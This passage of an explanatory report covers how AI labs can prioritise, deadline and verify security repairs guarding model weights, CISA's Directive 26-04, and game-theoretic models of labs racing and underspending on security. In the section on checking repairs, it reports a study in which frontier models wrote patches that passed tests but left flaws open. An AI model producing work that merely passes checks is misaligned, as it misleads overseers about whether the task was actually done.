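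The people who keep the list then test the claim, check for duplicates and assign the repair to someone with the authority to change the system. They tell the person who reported the problem what they decided, and later whether the repair worked. The researcher in Gladstone's account apparently never heard the outcome. Someone in that position can't tell whether the repair was made or forgotten, and may reasonably conclude that further reports are pointless.

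Some reports will be wrong or trivial, and the lab should close these with an explanation. It can also accept anonymous reports, although the team can't easily ask the people who send them questions. Anyone who disagrees with the decision on their report, or hears nothing by the promised date, needs a way to raise it with the board. OpenAI told TIME that its board's Safety and Security Committee oversees its security programme. Such a committee can oversee executives much better if it sometimes hears from other people.

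### Deadlines and accepted risks

The scores in the previous section show which repairs a lab should pay for first. To set a deadline for each repair, the lab also needs to know how fast expected loss builds up while the weakness stays open. In the previous section's example, patching the gateway would avoid about $41 million of expected loss a year, or $780,000 a week. If the lab allows at most $1 million of expected loss before each repair (an invented limit), the gateway's owner has nine days to patch it.

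| Weakness | Expected loss per week open | Days until it reaches $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on outbound data | $1.6 million | 4 |
| An unpatched gateway | $780,000 | 9 |
| Stolen logins | $420,000 | 17 |
| Too many staff with access | $240,000 | 29 |

Each row assumes that the other three weaknesses are still open. The data limit ranks third by score because it is expensive, but it has the shortest deadline because so much depends on it. Nobody could install one properly in four days, so its owner would have to arrange a temporary measure, such as having two people approve every large transfer, or ask a senior executive to accept the risk.

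Accepting a risk is sometimes right. Once the lab had made the other three repairs, for example, reducing staff access scored only 0.7, so it would have cost more than it saved. But an executive responsible for both research and security should sign the decision, and it should expire, perhaps after 90 days. The owner then has to make the repair or the executive has to sign again. A second renewal could go to the board.

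The low score depends on the assumption that the data limit stops employees as well as hackers. That assumption may turn out to be wrong, and without an expiry date nobody would have to check it again.

Executives may sign every risk acceptance they receive if signing is easier than arguing. The lab can counter this by showing the board all the accepted risks together, along with the chance of theft they leave. Twenty risks that each seemed tolerable may not seem so together, especially if several lie on the same attack path. The lab should calculate the combined chance of theft from the attack paths, because adding up the separate losses would count some thefts more than once.

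### CISA's Directive 26-04

On 10 June 2026, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, a compulsory order to civilian federal agencies. Under the directive, as CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) explains, the deadline for repairing a published vulnerability depends on four questions:

- Is the vulnerable machine publicly exposed?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities?
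- Can an attacker automate all the steps needed to exploit it?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control of the machine?

CISA publishes answers to all but the first question for every CVE number, so an agency mainly has to work out which of its machines are exposed. The answers have 16 possible combinations, which CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists with their deadlines:

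| Other conditions that apply | Flaw in the catalogue | Flaw not in the catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
| Total control | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
| Exposed | 14 days | 60 days |
| Automatable | 14 days | 60 days |
| Automatable, total control | 3 days and forensic check | 60 days |
| Exposed, automatable | 3 days | 14 days |
| Exposed, total control | 3 days and forensic check | 14 days |
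| All three | 3 days and forensic check | 3 days |

The long deadlines are meant to free up time to meet the short ones. CyberScoop reports that at one large agency CISA analysed, only 1 per cent of the flaws had to be fixed within three days, and 60 per cent could wait for the next upgrade.

Critics doubt that agencies can act so fast. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the CISA section responsible for the catalogue, expected three-day deadlines to be frequent and was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet them. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, called the timelines "bordering on unrealistic". These doubts are reasonable, since the median repair time in 2025 was 43 days. Agencies must start meeting the deadlines on 7 December 2026, so there will soon be evidence of whether they can.

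The forensic check is perhaps the most useful part for a lab to copy, because a repair keeps new attackers out but doesn't show whether someone has already got in. Under CISA's guidance, agencies collect evidence before they install the fix, since some of it is held only in a machine's memory and is lost when the power goes off. Each agency must then produce a report within 72 hours of the flaw entering the catalogue, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. If a hidden way to copy a lab's weights had been open for months, the lab would need this kind of investigation as much as the repair.

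The deadlines can also change with circumstances. If an agency takes a machine off the internet, for example, the flaw may move to a longer deadline. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, similarly lets cloud providers skip a full repair if they block the attack well enough. Providers must assume that attackers can automate a flaw's exploitation unless they have evidence otherwise, which seems sensible now that AI does so much of the work. FedRAMP's deadlines are maximums, and providers should act much faster.

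CISA recommends the approach to any organisation, but a lab should change the question about exposure. Paubox's *CISA orders agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days* explains that the directive puts machines at the edge of a network first because attackers already inside usually rely more on legitimate tools and accounts than on software flaws. Agencies are supposed to handle those attackers by other means, such as dividing up the network.

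Suppose a lab stores its weights on a server well inside its network, and a newly published flaw would give an attacker total control of that server. The server isn't exposed, the attack can't be automated, and nobody is known to have used it. Under the directive, the repair can wait for the next major upgrade. If the lab asks whether the server is on an attack path to the weights, instead of whether it is exposed, the deadline becomes 14 days.

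The directive also leaves gaps. Wiley points out that CISA's guidance doesn't deal with flaws that have no fix yet, or with those that attackers use before CISA adds them to the catalogue. The deadlines apply to published vulnerabilities, so they don't cover a supplier's tool with too much access or a careless approval procedure. For these weaknesses, a lab has to use its own estimates of expected loss.

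### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

AI is making repair deadlines harder to meet because it finds flaws faster than people fix them. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to find flaws in critical software. The company also searches open-source software for flaws and reports them to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers.

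By 2 November, Anthropic's public ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed, only 15 of them since September, and listed another 4,866 that the company had reported to maintainers. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) takes these figures from an analysis by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data.

Garrity's count, which puts the repair rate at about 4 per cent, makes it look worse than it is. Anthropic (2026) counted 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported, or 12 per cent, on its disclosure dashboard. The higher figure includes every flaw for which the maintainers have released a fix, while the lower one includes only those with the status "fixed" in the ledger (Cornelißen, *Glasswing*, 2026).

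Many of the reports were also recent, with 4,613 of the ledger's 7,349 entries less than two months old, according to figures in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The ledger also leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. In May, Anthropic reported that the latest Palo Alto Networks release had more than five times as many patches as usual. Companies with paid engineers can evidently patch faster, but this doesn't show whether they are fixing flaws as fast as they find them.

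Even 12 per cent leaves almost 4,500 reported flaws without a known fix. Most labs use a great deal of open-source software, so some of these flaws are probably in their systems. The maintainers, Anthropic and the outside firms that check its findings know the details, but the ledger shows only a coded fingerprint of each flaw until its disclosure period ends. Other labs therefore can't look the flaws up, and have to limit what an attacker could reach by exploiting any one program.

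Checking the findings takes longer than producing them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had found over 29,000 candidate flaws by October but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. The company remained "bottlenecked on our human capacity". It also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for them.

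Unchecked reports leave the checking to whoever receives them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, said in early November that he had received 45 reports from Anthropic, according to Poireault. VulnCheck found that, of the 34 that were public, curl had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed the other nine. Severity ratings can mislead too, and they hardly help anyone choose what to repair first if most findings are rated urgent. According to an analysis that Cornelißen cites, Claude rated 91.5 per cent of its findings critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way.

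Cornelißen runs a small AI scanning service that checks every finding and supplies proof before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and the maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of them. The comparison isn't neutral, and easy projects may explain part of the difference, but checking findings first probably makes maintainers more willing to act. A lab that scans its own systems with AI should also check and prove each finding before it assigns the repairs.

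Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lab confirms 100 weaknesses a month and repairs 60. After a year it has a backlog of 480, and if engineers always take the oldest first, a new weakness waits eight months. If ten of each month's 100 are serious and the engineers do those first, the serious ones wait only days. The backlog is just as long, but it consists of less serious weaknesses. The lab still has to review them now and then, because an attacker may be able to reach the weights by combining several minor weaknesses.

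### Checking that the repairs work

Someone other than the owner should declare a repair finished. That person, ideally whoever found the weakness, should first repeat the original attack and then try variations on it, because a change that blocks one route to a flaw may leave another open.

An independent retest is especially important when AI writes the repair, because without one a lab would miss a patch that passes its tests but leaves the flaw open. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write patches for six serious flaws under a range of conditions. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing how the program behaved, and few patches did. The models often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added checks that passed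 the tests but left the cause in place. Newer models may do better, and six complex flaws are not a typical sample.

An engineer may also undo a repair by rebuilding a server from an old template, or by restoring a permission because a colleague can't work without it. The lab should repeat simple tests automatically and record the date of the latest test in the inventory.

Retests cover one weakness at a time, so the red team also needs to test whole attack paths. It can start from an ordinary employee's account and try to copy a dummy weights file out of the lab, without knowing which repairs the lab has made. The lab then learns how far the team gets, how long it takes and whether anyone notices. Harris and Harris wanted the National Security Agency to work with every frontier lab alongside private red teams, partly because government specialists know more about how states attack.

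A few failed attempts by a red team are weak evidence of security. If each independent attempt had a 30 per cent chance of success, all five of five attempts would still fail about 17 per cent of the time. The lab learns more by finding out what stopped each attempt. If the same control stopped all five, the lab depends heavily on that control and should test what happens without it.

Outside auditors can check the list by repeating the tests on a random sample of closed items, confirming that every accepted risk has a valid signature, and looking for copies of the weights that the inventory omits. A small sample is often enough. If a tenth of the supposedly finished repairs don't work, a sample of 30 has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The auditors need access to internal systems, because otherwise the lab can dispute their findings, as Anthropic disputed the assessments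 of its security level.

### Measures that mislead

The number of closed items is easy to count, but a team can inflate it by doing the smallest repairs first. In the worked example, a team that made the three smaller repairs could report three times as many closed items as a team that installed only the data limit, yet it would leave the weights more exposed to theft.

The average time to repair has a different fault, because it normally includes only finished repairs. If a team closes 90 easy items in two days each and leaves 10 hard ones open for a year, its average is two days. Including the open items at their current age raises the average to 38 days. The age of the oldest open items is even more informative, especially for items past their deadlines.

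The number of weaknesses found can also mislead. It rises when a lab buys a better scanner, which makes the lab safer, and falls when staff stop reporting weaknesses, which makes it less safe. CISA's directive reflects a similar concern. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, wanted agencies to pay less attention to the number of flaws and more to the harm attackers could do with them, according to Defense One's *New CISA directive will reshape how agencies prioritize cyber risks, official says* (2026).

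The share of repairs that meet their deadline, calculated separately for each deadline, is a better measure than the average repair time. Tenable's *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders* recommends this change. A lab that meets 95 per cent of its 60-day deadlines and 40 per cent of its three-day ones has a serious problem that a single average would hide. Tenable, which sells security software, also suggests tracking how many machines are publicly exposed. The equivalent for a lab would be the number of people and programs that can read the weights.

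Owners can also game deadlines by arguing that a weakness deserves a lower score, which would give them more time. The argument may be right, since owners often know the system best. The people who keep the list should make any change to a score themselves, record the reason, and let the auditors see how often scores fall just before a deadline.

### When to score again

A lab should recalculate its scores after each major repair and when something outside the list changes. A more capable model in the lab usually makes a theft more harmful. If the expected harm doubles, expected loss builds up twice as fast, and the owner of the gateway has four or five days instead of nine. A more capable model in attackers' hands can raise the probabilities, even if the lab's own systems haven't changed.

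A new supplier's software may open a path to the weights as soon as it gets an account. The lab should score that access before granting it, while it is still easy to refuse or narrow, and again whenever the supplier changes its product or suffers a breach.

New evidence of exploitation can shorten a repair deadline. Under Directive 26-04, an agency has 60 days to repair a flaw that attackers can exploit automatically and that gives total control of an unexposed machine. Once CISA adds the flaw to the catalogue, the deadline becomes three days and the agency must also check for intruders. A lab should apply the same rule to evidence that never reaches a public catalogue, such as a warning from a supplier or a suspicious entry in its own logs.

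When the owner of a repair leaves or moves to another team, the entry may still name them even though they no longer work on it. The lab should reassign that person's open repairs on the same day it cancels their access.

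## Why competition between labs holds back security spending

A lab can score its weaknesses correctly and assign every repair, yet still skip work that most people would want done. One reason is that security work can delay a new model, and a late model may lose customers, investors and researchers to a rival. Another is that the lab bears only part of the harm from a theft. For example, US officials have revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic both developed software that can break some of the encryption protecting financial systems and national security information, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026). If a thief stole a model with that ability, banks and governments might lose far more than the lab.

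In the worked ranking, once the lab has patched its gateway and secured its logins, limiting outbound data costs $3 million and avoids another $26.6 million of expected loss a year. Suppose the limit also delays a release, and each week of delay costs the lab $20 million. That figure is invented, and lower than the $70 million estimated earlier for a company with Anthropic's revenue. Even so, a one-week delay would raise the cost of the limit to $23 million, close to the loss it avoids in a year.

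| Delay | Total cost | Worth it to the lab, which avoids $26.6 million? | Worth it if the lab counts everyone's losses, $266 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3 million | Yes | Yes |
| One week | $23 million | Yes | Yes |
| Two weeks | $43 million | No | Yes |

The last column assumes that a theft would do $10 billion of harm in total, including the lab's own $1 billion loss. On that basis, the limit would be worth a delay of up to 13 weeks. A lab that counts only its own losses would refuse any delay longer than about eight days.

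Competition makes the delay more expensive. Suppose $15 million of the $20 million is business the lab loses to rivals while it waits. If the rivals paused for the same two weeks, the delay would cost the lab only $10 million, and avoiding its own losses would be enough to justify installing the limit.

### A game with two labs

An invented game shows why neither lab wants to pause first. Two equally good labs, A and B, compete for a prize worth 100, such as the leading position in a market. Each can either secure its weights properly or rush. If both make the same choice, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If only one rushes, its chance rises to 70 per cent. A lab that rushes also expects to lose 5 through theft. Each cell gives lab A's payoff first.

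| | Lab B secures | Lab B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A secures | 50, 50 | 30, 65 |
| Lab A rushes | 65, 30 | 45, 45 |

If B secures its weights, A gets 65 by rushing and 50 by securing. If B rushes, A gets 45 by rushing and 30 by securing. In this prisoner's dilemma, each lab does better by rushing whatever the other does, so both rush and get 45, although each would get 50 if both secured their weights.

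Rushing adds 20 to a lab's expected winnings whatever its rival does, so a lab gains by rushing as long as its own expected loss from theft is below 20. Harm to other people doesn't affect the choice. If each lab that rushed also imposed an expected loss of 40 on the public, the payoffs in the table would stay the same, but the total value of the race, counting everyone, would be 100 if both labs secured their weights and 10 if both rushed.

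*Against racing to AGI* (2025) has a similar table for the race to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can. A side that holds back alone gets 0 while its rival gets 4, and each gets 1 if both race. The paper also argues that racing leaves less time for safety research, because dangerous models arrive sooner. Racing leaves less time for security work too. A secure data centre that takes three years to build will be ready for a model four years away, but not if racing cuts the wait to two years.

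In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) denies that today's race is a prisoner's dilemma. Karnofsky led Anthropic's latest rewrite of its safety policy but was giving his own views. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's slowdown as an opportunity. A rival in a prisoner's dilemma would do the same, so the test is whether these companies would accept a slowdown that applied to everyone.

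A lab that is behind might not want an agreement that both labs secure their weights. Suppose that the leader wins 70 per cent of the time if both secure their weights, but only 55 per cent if both rush, because rushing makes the outcome more random. If winning is worth 100 and the follower loses 5 to theft when both rush, it gets 40 when both rush and 30 when both secure. It would reject an agreement that the leader wants, so the leader would have to pay it to agree, or a government would have to compel it.

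### *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

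Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now faces an extra risk ε of disaster. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*)

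If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With μ equal to 1, the results are:

| Teams | Enmity | Safety each team chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

Disaster becomes more likely with more teams, more enmity between them and, surprisingly, more information about each other's capabilities. If two teams with an enmity of 1 know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent. The leading team then sets its safety level to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a team that is only just ahead takes hardly any precautions.

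Labs have even less reason to guard against theft than this model implies. In the model, a disaster destroys the winner's prize, whereas a lab whose weights are stolen still has its AI model and most of its customers. The model also assumes that only the winner's precautions affect the risk, but a thief can steal from any lab with a good AI model. Suppose two labs have similar AI models, and each has a 10 per cent chance of theft if it rushes and 1 per cent if it doesn't. The chance that a thief gets at least one copy is 19 per cent if both rush, 11 per cent if one does, and 2 per cent if neither does. If spies move on to the easier target, one lab's effort may achieve even less for everyone else.

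*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews later models and separates the effects of the contest from those of a danger that all the labs share. In one model, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting the industry among more companies shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. In another, Fudenberg and Koh find that two companies keep racing if the risk is low and stop if it is high, and that a slower pace is harder to sustain when each can hide its capabilities. Companies that have agreed to slow down need to see that the others are doing so, while the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose only once and have no agreement to keep. This difference explains why Fudenberg and Koh's finding about hidden capabilities seems to contradict the earlier result about information.

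### Security that protects others

The economics of ordinary cybersecurity gives another reason for underspending. Fedele and Roner (2020), in *Dangerous Games*, survey this research and combine much of it in one model. When companies share a network, money that one spends on security also protects the others. Suppose that a breach would cost each company *L*, and that a company's chance of a breach is 1/(*I* + *kS* + 1), where *I* is its own spending, *S* is what the others spend in total, and *k* is the share of the protection that spills over. If each of *N* companies looks after only itself, it spends:

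*I* = (√*L* − 1) / (1 + (*N* − 1)*k*)

With *L* at 100 and *k* at 0.5, the model gives:

| Companies | What each spends | Chance of a breach | Best spending for the group | Chance of a breach at that level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10% | 9 | 10% |
| 2 | 6 | 10% | 7.5 | 8.2% |
| 5 | 3 | 10% | 5.4 | 5.8% |

When one company's security spending also protects others, each spends less itself, so none ends up safer than it would be alone. AI labs are partly in this position because they share cloud providers, suppliers and open-source software. A lab that pays to repair a widely used open-source program also protects its rivals, so they may prefer to wait for it to pay.

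Competition can also increase security spending. If customers leave a hacked company for a rival, each company has a reason to spend more than is best for the companies as a group, because part of its gain comes at the rival's expense. Acemoglu and colleagues, in a 2016 paper that Fedele and Roner discuss, found that companies may also overspend to divert attackers to other targets.

Neither effect seems likely to outweigh the harm to outsiders from a theft of weights. Customers can punish a lab only for breaches they hear about, and the public learned of the breach of OpenAI's staff forum about 15 months after the staff did. Overspending in these economic models usually means spending more than is best for the companies alone, and Garcia and Horowitz found in 2007 that companies may be spending too little once their customers are included. Weight theft could also harm many people who aren't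 customers.

### What labs have said and done

Labs don't seem to publish separate figures for security spending, so outsiders can't easily check Anne Neuberger's complaint in December 2026 that the spending doesn't match what the labs say about their models' risks. Mehta reports that the improvements Brianna Rosen wants, such as isolated systems and tighter limits on staff access, could slow model development.

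In August 2026, current and former OpenAI employees told Wired that pressure to ship products quickly "made it difficult for staffers to sufficiently prioritize safety, security, and alignment", according to Transformer's *America’s sloppiness could boost China’s AI race*. Insiders at some top labs had already made similar complaints to Gladstone AI. People who work on security may be inclined to think it gets too little attention, but they are also best placed to know what management refused.

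Transformer also describes a flaw that could expose the full reasoning of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to anyone trying to imitate them. Researchers reported it in May, and the companies had done nothing about it by August. Transformer blames the pace of development and the pressure to keep up, though the delay alone doesn't establish the cause. Keeping up with fast progress can evidently take priority over security even without a commercial rival. The UK's AI Security Institute, which has no products to sell, said its own tests had weak internet controls because models were improving so fast that it had put building harder tests first.

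The best evidence comes from changes to Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which sets out the precautions its models need. In May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 protections, the company excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard had to cover. Previously, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called the revision minor. Karnofsky thinks stopping sophisticated staff with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time available.

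A bigger change came in February 2026. Earlier versions of the policy implied that Anthropic would stop developing more capable models if it couldn't protect them well enough. The most capable models would need protection from state-backed thieves. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do regardless of other companies from what it thought the whole industry should do (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's own security targets became nonbinding public goals, and the company said that the strictest measures might be impossible without collective action.

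Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would need state-proof security within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it by a comparable amount. He wrote that if the most capable states made the weights a top target, the necessary measures would seem "incompatible in any near term with being a high-velocity AI development company".

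*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary, says that Anthropic abandoned commitments including a promise not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. Karnofsky replies that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. Either way, the company has said it would be willing to do more if its competitors did too, as the two-lab game predicts. Karnofsky also gives a reason that has little to do with rivals. He worries that Anthropic's focus on weights, especially on bandwidth limits, took effort away from many small improvements that would protect against a wider range of attacks.

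Other labs had less to give up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that some developers had committed to protecting their weights from criminal gangs and insiders, while others had made no public security commitments. It also found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. An executive could take that as a reason to put the private loss from theft closer to 5 than 20, even though a successful spy would try to leave no evidence.

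### Reasons to guard a lead

Supporters of light regulation argue that labs already have strong reasons to protect themselves, according to War on the Rocks (2025), which itself argues for stricter security. In the game, this would mean the private loss from theft is well above 5. A thief might destroy the whole prize, for instance by using the stolen model to undercut the winner.

Suppose a lab that rushes and wins has a probability *q* of losing everything to theft, instead of the fixed loss of 5. If its rival secures its weights, rushing is worth 70 × (1 − *q*), which is less than the 50 from securing once *q* exceeds 29 per cent. If the rival rushes, rushing is worth 50 × (1 − *q*), which is less than the 30 from securing once *q* exceeds 40 per cent. Above 40 per cent, both labs will secure their weights without outside pressure. Between 29 and 40 per cent, each lab does best by doing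 what the other does, so they could either both rush or both secure their weights.

In the chapter "Lock Down the Labs" of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner writes that competing trading firms such as Jane Street keep their secrets, even though people told him that an hour's conversation could give away a firm's whole advantage. But a trading firm that loses its advantage should soon see its profits fall, while a lab may never find out that someone has a copy of its weights, and may attribute a rival's progress to good research.

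A lab with a long lead can take more precautions without falling behind, as *Racing to the Precipice* argues, but few labs seem to have one. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5, Miles Brundage judged in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in large language models. He thought companies were gradually tightening security, doing as much as they believed they could afford.

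They have done more since then. In August 2025 OpenAI put an FBI veteran in charge of its corporate security. The same year, Anthropic set up a national security advisory council that includes a former deputy director of the CIA, as Constantin reports. In August 2026 OpenAI delayed its Astra model, tightened its security controls and paused some internal use after finding that the model might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. Dean Ball, by then an OpenAI employee, told followers that some of these decisions slowed internal development and were costly.

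The Astra delay is the best counterexample to the two-lab game, because OpenAI accepted a real loss of speed. Hiring experienced people and appointing advisers are weaker evidence, since they hardly delay a release. Companies can also compete to look responsible. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first policy in 2023. However, a framework is much cheaper to copy than an isolated data centre.

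Brundage disagrees with "security doomers", by which he means people who think labs can't protect AI from the best state attackers, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He agrees that protecting most algorithmic secrets probably isn't worthwhile, but his main argument is that weights are easier to protect because they are large and hardly anyone needs direct access to them. He compares them to the private keys that secure internet commerce, which companies use constantly but rarely lose. If he is right, a lab could protect its most sensitive models strictly while slowing the rest of its work much less, and its rivals would gain less by rushing.

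### When too much security loses the race

A lab that spends too much on security can lose its lead even if nothing is stolen. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic argues that if it slowed down alone, less responsible companies could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument is convenient for Anthropic, and every competitor could make it too. But Brundage similarly argues that a measure would be untenable for any lab if it halved the speed of research or annoyed researchers so much that they left for a competitor.

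Aschenbrenner calls this a tragedy of the commons. A 10 per cent slowdown from security measures may hurt one lab in competition with the others, but the country would do better if every lab accepted it. He writes that it is better to progress at 90 per cent of full speed and keep an advantage than to lose the whole advantage to theft.

When security work slows a lab, the growth of its lead over a rival falls by a larger percentage than its own rate of progress. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American labs advance by 100 units a year and a foreign rival advances by 80 without stealing anything. The lead grows by 20 units a year. If security slows the American labs to 90, the lead grows by only 10, so a 10 per cent slowdown halves the gain. Even security that stopped all theft would then be worthwhile only if the labs would otherwise have had a more than 50 per cent chance of losing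 the whole gain to thieves. If the rival advanced by only 40 units, the yearly gain would fall from 60 to 50, and the chance of theft would need to be only about 17 per cent.

Strict security therefore makes most sense for a leader whose rivals depend on theft. Aschenbrenner believed that American research was far ahead of China's, and his conclusion is harder to reach for someone who thinks the race is close. Apart from this arithmetic, he argued that a lead of a year or two would give developers time to make powerful AI safe, while a lead of a month or two would not. He also argued that if governments eventually insist on extreme security, labs that start early will lose less time than labs that have to do everything at once.

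### What each remedy changes

In the original game, a lab that rushes gains 20 in expected winnings and loses 5, for a net gain of 15. A remedy has to eliminate that net gain.

| Remedy | Effect on the game | What is needed if nothing else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Shared standard with a penalty | Rushing costs more | An expected penalty above 15 |
| State help | Securing the weights slows a lab less | A lab that rushes alone wins less than 55 per cent of the time |
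| Liability | A lab pays for more of the harm from theft | An expected private loss above 20 |
| Outside audits | Others can see which labs rushed | With a penalty of 30, auditors catch more than half of them |

Weaker remedies can work together. If state help cut the rushing lab's chance of winning to 62 per cent and liability raised its expected loss to 13, both labs would do better by securing their weights.

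With a shared standard, a lab that has to delay also loses less business if its rivals are waiting too. But each lab still gains 15 by quietly breaking the standard, so a promise with no penalty for breaking it is weak. A national standard also wouldn't bind foreign competitors. And if a standard asks for more than labs can do, it may distort their judgement. Under Anthropic's old policy, Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the abilities that would have triggered a pause, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions.

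Government help can lower the cost of security for every lab. Brundage wants governments and philanthropists to pay for confidential computing and for shared software that lets staff work with a model without being able to copy it. No single lab would receive the full benefit of this work, so each has too little reason to pay for it. Aschenbrenner cites an unnamed security expert who thought that, even after a complete private crash programme to improve security, China could probably still steal the weights if it made the theft its top priority.

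Threat intelligence works by changing what a lab believes. Rosen wants the government to give AI companies classified assessments of the threats they face. A lab that estimated its expected loss from theft at 5 might learn from an assessment that 25 was more realistic, and stop rushing. Another lab might learn that it had been too worried, though labs that rely on publicly known cases are more likely to have guessed too low.

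A White House memorandum of April 2026 directs federal departments to share intelligence with AI developers about foreign attempts to imitate their models by distillation. The Next Web (2026) reports that it announced no sanctions. A House committee unanimously approved the proposed Deterring American AI Model Theft Act that month, according to CNAS (2026). The bill also deals with models that foreign companies copy through queries. Because both measures address a different threat from weight theft, neither would do much to reduce the cost of guarding the weights.

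Liability makes the lab pay for some of the harm a theft does to others. The data limit would be worth a two-week delay to the lab if a theft cost it about $1.6 billion instead of $1 billion. Making the lab pay 7 per cent of other people's $9 billion in losses would be enough. If courts could trace only one theft in three to the lab responsible, the share would have to be about 21 per cent. Liability can't make a lab pay more than it has, however. Fear of lawsuits also gives a lab a reason to keep a theft quiet, so liability would have to be combined with a legal duty to report thefts.

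Outside audits will soon get their first large trial. On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. The companies have to hire their auditors a month before minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027. The audits' effect on theft will depend on whether those standards cover the weights and whether auditors can test internal systems.

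An audit changes the payoffs only if someone penalises a lab for what the auditors find. Without a penalty, a lab that rushes while its rival secures its weights still gets 65. Under a voluntary accord, the penalty may be no more than embarrassment. Karnofsky thinks embarrassment is still a strong incentive inside a company, because managers are annoyed when the company misses a public goal and performance reviews reflect the failure.

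Audits could work without any penalty if the chance of losing the whole prize to theft is between 29 and 40 per cent, because each lab then wants to secure its weights as long as the other does. Auditors would only have to show each lab that its rival is securing its weights. They could publish how well each lab protects its weights without revealing how capable its unreleased models are. Information about capabilities makes the race in *Racing to the Precipice* more dangerous. An agreement to slow development would be harder to audit without sharing that information, because each lab would need it to know that the others were complying.
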